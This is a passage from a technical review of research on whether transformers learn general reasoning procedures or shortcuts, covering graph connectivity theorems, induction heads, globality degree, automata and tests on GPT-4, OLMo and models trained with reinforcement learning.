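where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network starts from *h* = [*I*, *A*], the identity matrix next to the adjacency matrix. If *W* is also the identity, the first layer appends (ignoring the factor 1/*n*)

$$(I + A^2)\,[\,I,\; A\,] = [\,I + A^2,\;\; A + A^3\,]$$

An entry of *A*<sup>*k*</sup> counts the walks of *k* steps between two nodes. A step can stay in place, because every node is paired with itself, so the entry is positive whenever the nodes are at most *k* links apart. One layer therefore reaches three links. In general, if each node has information about all nodes within distance *r*, two nodes up to 2*r* apart have overlapping neighbourhoods and can attend to each other. Copying the other node's neighbourhood then adds another *r*. The second layer applies this to a reach of 3 and gets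 to 9, and *L* layers reach 3<sup>*L*</sup>. (Path-merging only doubles the distance at each layer.)

Two layers can therefore solve any graph whose diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes, is at most 9. This includes the two-chain graphs, because the ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart.

A second theorem shows that the simplified network can do no better if all its weights are nonnegative and the graph has enough nodes. For two layers, 23 nodes are enough, and any such network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 10. The network either links nodes from separate parts of some graph, an error that nonnegative weights cannot cancel, or keeps the parts separate, in which case its reach at most triples with each layer. In the experiments, trained networks with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate up to distances of 9 and 27 respectively, and unreliable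 beyond them, even though their weights were not constrained to be nonnegative. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9.

### A shortcut through node degrees

Renaming the nodes of a graph does not change which ones are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer respects this symmetry and has nonnegative weights, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only between nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods and computes the powers of *A*. The other adds up information over the whole graph and gives each pair of nodes a score that depends on quantities such as the product of their degrees (numbers of links).

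Degrees are a useful clue in random graphs because two nodes with many links probably both belong to the largest connected part. They are useless on two cliques, where every node has nine links, so a pair from different cliques gets the same score as a pair from the same clique.

The training theorem concerns the competition between the two parts. Let φ<sub>*ij*</sub> be the probability that the network gives to nodes *i* and *j* being connected, and let *D*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the amount by which strengthening the degree shortcut would raise their score. The loss then changes with the strength of the shortcut in proportion to

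$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,j\ \text{unconnected}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i,j\ \text{connected}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Big]$$

If this is positive, gradient descent weakens the shortcut. An unconnected pair always counts against the shortcut with a weight of 1, while a connected pair counts in its favour with a weight that depends on how well the network already does. That weight is about 0.01 when φ is 0.99 and 99 when φ is 0.01.

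Early in training, the network gives low probabilities to most connected pairs, so the shortcut grows. The algorithm then begins to predict the pairs within its reach correctly, and those pairs have almost no further effect on training. Pairs beyond its reach still have a large effect, because only the shortcut can raise their scores. Graphs with a diameter of more than 3<sup>*L*</sup> therefore keep strengthening the shortcut, while unconnected pairs in smaller graphs push it towards zero. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, the shortcut's share of the weights rose for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps and then fell.

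The theorem states that training removes the shortcut entirely if the first sum is larger than the second. It assumes the simplified network, nonnegative weights of the symmetric form, a particular version of the cross-entropy loss, and gradient descent on that loss averaged over all possible graphs. The condition depends on the probabilities at the end of training, so the data alone are not enough to check it.

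Connected graphs with a large diameter most clearly favor the shortcut, but the opening experiment contained few of them. With 20 nodes and a link probability of 0.08, an average of about four nodes per graph have no links, so hardly any of the graphs are connected. Most graphs with distant pairs therefore also contained unconnected pairs, which discouraged the shortcut, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect was larger.

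### Removing the graphs that are out of reach

In a test suggested by the theory, Ye and colleagues trained the standard two-layer transformer again, using only random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. The network generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques. The architecture and objective were unchanged, so the improvement came from the change in data.

The training data also had to include graphs at the limit of the network's reach, which is three links for a one-layer network. When the training graphs had diameters of at most 2, the network handled short chains but failed on slightly longer ones. When they had diameters of up to 4, it struggled with both. A limit of 3 gave the best results overall. The data can include a small share of larger graphs, since a simplified network trained on such a mix still solved every two-chain graph, as long as the algorithmic part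 made up roughly 90% of its weights.

The failure of deeper networks is harder to explain. Three layers can reach 27 links, and no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so all the original training graphs would be within reach. This should remove the reward for the shortcut, yet adding layers did not help. Ye and colleagues point to the lack of training graphs at the limit of the deeper network's reach. That explains why a network might fail on distances longer than those in training, but not obviously why it would fail on two cliques.

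### Two rules that fit equally well

The algorithm and the degree shortcut have different losses, but *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which two rules both fit the training data perfectly. A trigger token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and the network must predict that the token after the first trigger will also follow the second. In training, the number of random tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger.

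With three random tokens in each gap, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the token to copy is at position 5. A network can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, a mechanism known as an induction head. It can also copy the token halfway along the sequence without using the triggers. This second rule fails when the two gaps differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues prove that the variety of gap lengths decides which rule a simple network learns. If *q*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> is the share of training sequences with gaps of length *ℓ*, they measure variety by

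$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A lower ratio means more variety. *R* is 1 if every gap has length 3, 0.27 if lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, and 0.20 if lengths from 13 to 18 are equally common. The network learns the general rule when *R* is below one threshold and the positional shortcut when *R* is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens.

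The positional shortcut needs a separate association for each length, such as from position 9 to position 5 and from position 11 to position 6, and only sequences of that length strengthen it. The general rule looks for a trigger, and every sequence with that trigger strengthens it. Spreading the data over more lengths therefore weakens the shortcut, while using more triggers leaves fewer sequences to strengthen the general rule for each one.

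The proof assumes a single layer that receives the preceding token as part of each input, and it covers only one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way showed the same trend with a less sharp transition. The theorem may explain why, in the celebrity biographies, varied text about some people changed how the network stored fixed text about others. When a rule works across many kinds of examples, all of them reinforce it, but nobody has proved this for stored facts.

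### When a small part of the input gives no clue

Each training graph in the connectivity experiments came with an answer for every pair of nodes, including neighbours. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) gave the network only one yes-or-no answer per graph and asked when training can begin to make progress.

In the main task, the network has to decide whether two nodes in a graph of 2*n* nodes are connected. Half of the graphs consist of two separate cycles of *n* nodes, with one of the two nodes in each. The others are a single cycle of 2*n* nodes, with the two nodes on opposite sides. Any *n* − 1 edges look the same in both cases, because they are too few to complete a cycle of *n* nodes.

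Abbe and colleagues call the number of tokens that a learner has to combine the globality degree. It is the smallest *k* for which some set *S* of *k* input positions satisfies

$$I\big(X[S],\, \hat P_X;\; Y\big) \;\ge\; n^{-c}$$

for some constant *c*. Here *I* is mutual information, *X*[*S*] are the tokens at those positions, *Y* is the answer, and *P̂<sub>X</sub>* records how often each token occurs in the input. In other words, *k* tokens, together with the overall counts, have to give a clue that does not vanish too quickly as the problem grows. For the cycle task, the degree is at least *n*.

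In the experiments, the number of updates needed to learn the task grew roughly exponentially with *n*. When *n* was 7 or more, a network with 10 million parameters did not learn it within 100,000 updates, each on 512 new examples. The task was far easier on random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, where the network passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates. But it seems to have predicted the answer from the nodes' degrees, the same shortcut as in the connectivity study. A low globality degree therefore means only that the network can learn something predictive of the answer, which may lead to a shortcut.

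Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat a constant answer exactly when the globality degree stays bounded as the input grows. They prove part of the negative direction, that an unbounded degree prevents efficient learning, for a variant with three tracks and *n* stages. At each stage, the edges rearrange the tracks at random. After the last stage, either every track returns to its own start, with probability 1/3, or all three join into one long cycle, with probability 2/3. These probabilities stay the same for a learner that misses a single stage, so knowing the others doesn't help. Bachmann and Nagarajan's exponential-search proposition relies on a similar lack of partial credit.

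The theorem covers transformers of any polynomial size with random initial weights and no causal mask. Training uses gradient descent on the average loss, with limits on precision and on the number of steps. Under these assumptions, the network never does noticeably better than always giving the same answer.

This fits Frydenlund's path-star results. The globality degree grows with the length of the arm when every goal is at the end of an arm, but stays low when the goals' positions vary. Because the measure describes how difficulty grows, it can't show that arms of five nodes are impossible to learn. It also doesn't explain why the networks of Saparov and colleagues often got stuck on large balanced graphs, even though these include many short searches.

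The positive half of the conjecture is unproven, and the parity experiments with short answers fit it poorly. The count of ones determines the parity of a whole string, so the globality degree is minimal, yet accuracy on those short answers stayed at chance for 50-bit strings after next-token training. However, those networks were decoders, which the conjecture does not strictly cover.

### Worked steps and simple examples

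Worked steps can lower the globality degree, because each step becomes a separate target. Suppose the network has to find the parity of *k* particular bits in a longer string. Without steps, any *k* − 1 of those bits give no information about the answer, so the degree is *k* (for *k* up to half the length of the string). Writing out the running parity after each bit lowers the degree to 2.

For the cycle task, the steps follow the arrows from the first node until they reach the second node or return to the start. This lowers the degree to 3, because the current node and the two ends of one edge together give some information about the next node. A decoder trained on text that included these steps learned the task easily, even for larger cycles. Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to show that networks still fail if they can write intermediate tokens but are not trained on what to write.

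Low globality doesn't guarantee that a network learns a general procedure either. In one experiment, all graphs had 24 nodes, but the path took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The network quickly became perfect on the training distribution but failed on the longer paths. It succeeded when Abbe and colleagues hid the earlier steps, so that each new step depended only on the question and the latest step. The same method extended parity from 30 bits to between 50 and 55, and addition from 10 digits to 18. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with nested expressions when their networks read each subproblem in isolation. The globality theorem doesn't predict this difference, because the steps are easy to learn in both formats.

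Under an objective other than next-token prediction, simple examples can serve the same purpose as worked steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a linear transformer trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the outcome, to follow a chain of nodes. If enough training problems need only a few steps, the network learns to follow the chain in polynomial time and also solves longer problems that were not in training. Without such problems, its output barely changes even after exponentially long training. The need for short problems therefore also arises without the next-token loss.

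### Exact solutions that break outside the training data

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that seem to require step-by-step computation. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. For parity, the state is 0 or 1, and each 1 in the input flips it. The network reads the whole input and must output the state after every symbol.

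Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a solution can be right on every input of a given length, so it is not necessarily a shortcut in the sense used elsewhere in this report, and "shallow solution" is a safer name. They prove three main results about what transformers can represent:

- For any finite automaton, a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough. The network combines the effects of neighbouring symbols, then of neighbouring pairs, and so on.
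- For a large class called solvable automata, the number of layers does not depend on the length at all. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention counts the ones and the feed-forward step checks whether the count is odd.
- For the remaining automata, no fixed number of layers is enough for all lengths, if the network has polynomial width and limited precision. This depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture about circuits.

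None of these theorems establishes what training will find, so Liu and colleagues ran experiments. They trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with random inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs, although training was unstable.

Some of these automata compose random permutations, like the shuffled tracks that Abbe and colleagues proved unlearnable. The training targets probably explain the difference. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state after every symbol, so each example also contained all the shorter problems. When they revealed only a small share of the states, the transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution. A recurrent network, which updates one state at a time, learned equally well either way.

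The learned solutions generalized poorly. A network that finds parity by counting has to learn separately which counts are odd. Fewer than one in 10,000 random 100-bit strings contain more than 70 ones, so training hardly covers such counts. Accuracy fell when the test strings contained a different share of ones than the training strings, was worse for counts that were rare in training, and dropped sharply on longer inputs. Training with randomly shifted positions helped with longer inputs but did not solve the problem. A shallow solution that is exact in theory can therefore become a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data when training teaches only part of it.

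Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by combining worked steps with a bias in attention towards recent tokens. The network then wrote out each state and computed the next one from it, and its accuracy stayed perfect on longer strings and on strings with different proportions of ones. Because they changed both the text and the attention mechanism, the result does not show that worked steps alone would have been enough.

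## The same tasks given to pretrained models

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on generated problems. Commercial language models have also learned from a large part of the web, which may have taught them to search, compare or work backwards. Some researchers have given such models the same kinds of problems as the small networks, and others have mixed the problems into ordinary training text. Their results mostly agree with those from small networks. But the leading models have gone through several kinds of training, so it is hard to trace their successes and failures to any one kind.

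### GPT-4 on iGSM problems

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on simplified iGSM problems with 2 to 20 operations. They reduced the arithmetic to modulo 5, used only four items per category, and began each problem with a paragraph explaining which items could contain which. The prompt also included five solved examples. They tested 30 problems at each length and checked only the final number, which was zero about 32% of the time.

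GPT-4 Turbo did little better than guessing on problems with 9 or more operations, and GPT-4o on problems with 11 or more. These limits are approximate because, with 30 problems per length, the standard error near chance is about 8.5 percentage points. The 12-layer network still did far better, solving 99% of 15-operation problems in the harder original version.

The contrast has more to do with training data than with size or general reasoning ability. The small network had trained on about 39 billion tokens of iGSM problems, while GPT-4 had five examples and whatever it had learned from other text. GPT-4's general training evidently had not given it a procedure it could apply reliably to this unfamiliar format.

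GPT-4 also made mistakes like those of the small networks. It computed quantities the answer did not need, or tried to compute a quantity before its inputs were available. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings apply to larger models. However, they give examples of these mistakes without counting them, and when the arithmetic and format are easy, few other kinds of error are possible on such problems.

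### Reversing and comparing real facts

Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 their questions about stored facts between June and September 2023. To test inverse search, they gave the models a sentence from a Jane Austen novel and asked for the one before or after it. On 2,873 sentence pairs from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 correctly produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%.

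The models also did poorly at supplying the first character of a common Chinese idiom from the other three, and at naming a person from a birth date, birthplace and occupation. The test on people was biased toward the forward direction because it included only the 4,779 people whose birth dates GPT-3.5 had already given correctly. The Austen test did not select its items this way, so it is better evidence of a gap between the two directions.

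For comparison, GPT-4 was asked whether one person was born before another and told to answer only yes or no. The table shows the results, each based on 1,000 random pairs of people.

| Birth years | Correct answers (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 1950 | 71.1 | 51.0 |
| 1900 to 1910 | 52.3 | 54.5 |

GPT-4 could give almost all of these birth dates when asked directly. In the examples Allen-Zhu and Li print, it also compared dates correctly once it had written them down. The small networks behaved the same way when comparing people's majors.

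Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 did better on the longer period because its training data contained more relevant examples. But the pairs were also easier, because two random birth dates are about 17 years apart on average in the longer period and less than 4 in the shorter one. A model with only a rough idea of when each person lived would do much better on pairs from the longer period.

Allen-Zhu and Li present these tests only as illustrations, because they could not check which questions GPT-4 had already seen in training. The same problem limits the support for their suggestion that larger models will not easily overcome the weaknesses. Commercial models also differ in data and training method as well as size, so comparing two of them does not isolate the effect of size.

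### Tests since GPT-4

The GPT-4 results are too old to show what current models can do, and scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on these exact tests are hard to find. However, researchers have built newer tests from the same material. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses 400 iGSM problems, 100 each with a maximum of 2, 4, 8 and 16 operations.

*GSM-Infinite* (2025) extends the generator to produce problems of any length with any number of operations. In the original problems, the unstated steps are all totals, which need only addition and multiplication. The extended generator can also give a total and make one of its parts the unknown. A version of the manatee problem could give the number of organs per manatee and the number of salivary glands, with the number of ilea as the unknown. Solving it takes an unstated subtraction, and other problems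 take a division. Scores on the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

Pretrained models still had difficulty with reversed facts in 2026, including the model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on forward facts alone. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tested whether written reasoning could help. The method trains a model to propose candidate answers and then check each one against what it has learned about that candidate. This is similar to running a network on every name to find the one that best fits the attributes, but it takes less compute.

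The strategy sometimes works, but the models often check facts unreliably, and the paper concludes that strict reversals remain difficult. Even with written reasoning, a model has to generate the right candidate before it can check it.

### iGSM problems in ordinary training text

A more controlled approach is to train a larger model on ordinary text with some of the synthetic problems mixed in. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) did this in *Train Once, Answer All* with OLMo-2-1B, an openly documented language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They retrained it from scratch on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text, and replaced 0.09% of the training data with iGSM problems. They then compared the retrained model with the original, giving both a few solved examples in the prompt.

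The model trained with iGSM problems did significantly better. It also solved some problems longer than those in its training data, a small but statistically significant effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk note the similarity to the small networks trained only on iGSM. The new model achieved this with about 180 million tokens of iGSM problems, roughly a two-hundredth of what the small networks received. Both models were trained with the next-token objective, so the improvement came from the data.

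The same training run included nine other experiments to save computation, and these could have affected the result. Together, the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and interactions between them were negligible in a separate test. A larger source of uncertainty is the use of only one run at this size, because small networks trained on iGSM varied a good deal between runs.

Bordt and Pawelczyk also argue that the model did not rely on shortcuts, citing one example in which it wrote the shortest solution to an 11-step problem. This is weak evidence, since a correct solution to one problem does not show how the model solved the rest. Using a program to check the steps of every solution would be a much better test.

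Another experiment in the same run added texts about invented entities. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often they appeared in later training. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly without any examples in the prompt. A larger model can therefore learn invented facts from a small part of its training text well enough to answer some questions about them. But the algorithm did not control how much the wording of the facts varied, so the experiment does not test the main finding from the biographies.

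### Reasoning data in a trillion tokens

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is the largest controlled comparison. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline had no dedicated reasoning data. For the other models, reasoning data made up 20% of the mix and came from a large, diverse collection, a small, high-quality one, or both. The team then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.

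The models with reasoning data in pretraining beat the baseline by an average of 16% after pretraining, 9.3% after fine-tuning and 19% after reinforcement learning. By these figures, the lead shrank after fine-tuning and grew only after reinforcement learning, though Akter and colleagues describe it as growing after fine-tuning. After pretraining, the diverse collection also gave results about 9% better on average than the small high-quality one. This agrees with the small-network experiments in which varied training text helped.

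Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their main evidence is that doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data improved it by about 4% but still left it about 3% behind the weakest model pretrained on reasoning data. However, those models had about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining (20% of a trillion), which the baseline never received. The comparison therefore changes both the timing and the amount of reasoning data. Giving the baseline the same 200 billion tokens at the end of pretraining would isolate the effect of timing.

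The study shows that the choice of pretraining data still matters at this scale, even after reinforcement learning. It is less informative about what the models learned, because it tested them on mathematics, science and code benchmarks, which make it hard to tell a general procedure from a shortcut.

### What later training stages add

Even a complete set of scores for current leading models would not settle whether next-token training can teach these tasks, because such models are also trained with reinforcement learning and write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. As Puduppully and colleagues explain, the published recipes for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly reward correct final answers and do not check whether each step is valid.

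If one of these models solved every path-star graph, the success could be due to its pretraining data, to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, or to the extra computation that written reasoning provides. The model might also have trained on path-star graphs, since the task has been public since 2024. A failure would be just as hard to attribute to one cause, because the model would have had both next-token training and reinforcement learning.

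Zhang and colleagues separated some of these effects in models with 100 million parameters, trained on problems from the GSM-Infinite generator. The study did not test larger models, but it included every training stage that a current model goes through, with known data at each stage.

They first asked whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. To tell the difference, they measured both the accuracy of a single attempt and pass@128, the share of problems on which at least one of 128 attempts is right. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so training that raises its single-attempt accuracy from 5% to 90% hardly changes pass@128.

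On problems with 2 to 10 operations, the range used in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. On longer problems, it also improved pass@128, most consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could already do reliably. The parity networks showed the first effect, since they had learned the long procedure before rewards made them use it consistently.

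In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the range of problems the same and changed the objective. Five models started from the same pretrained network and trained further on problems with 11 to 14 operations. One used only next-token training, one used only reinforcement learning, and three used both, with the compute divided in different proportions. Next-token training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on new problems in that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better. Since the training problems came from the same range, these differences are evidence that the objective matters and that the better choice depends on the test.

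The success of reinforcement learning also depended on small amounts of pretraining data from the setting being tested. In a third experiment, pretraining included long problems in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths in both settings. The models learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations in the second setting when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but did not learn to solve long problems there when it made up 0% or 0.1%.

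People outside the company that trained a commercial model probably don't know whether 0.1% or 1% of the training text covered a particular kind of problem. In the small networks, a difference of this size determined whether reinforcement learning worked, and iGSM problems visibly improved the OLMo model even though they made up only 0.09% of the training data. A high score after reinforcement learning could therefore depend on a part of the pretraining data too small for outsiders to notice.

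### How far small networks are a guide

The best argument for studying small networks is that researchers can change one thing at a time and retrain. Several findings from small networks have also held in tests of larger or pretrained models, including GPT-4 and OLMo. GPT-2 large also failed on path-star graphs, even though it had already been trained on ordinary text.

But pretraining can also change the outcome. On PrOntoQA, for example, the advantage of next-token training over training on the answer alone did not carry over to a pretrained GPT-2. The ranking of two objectives in small networks may therefore reverse in a model pretrained on language.

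Small networks are better evidence that something is possible than that it is impossible. The iGSM networks showed that next-token training can teach a long calculation, and no result from a larger model could change that. Their failures are harder to generalise, because a larger model might succeed through its size, its pretraining or both.

Researchers could test this using a model with published training data and saved copies from each training stage. They could give every copy the same generated problems, with and without written steps. If the model first succeeded after reinforcement learning, they could take the copy saved before that stage and train it on the same problems with the next-token objective. This would show whether success required the reward or only the new problems.
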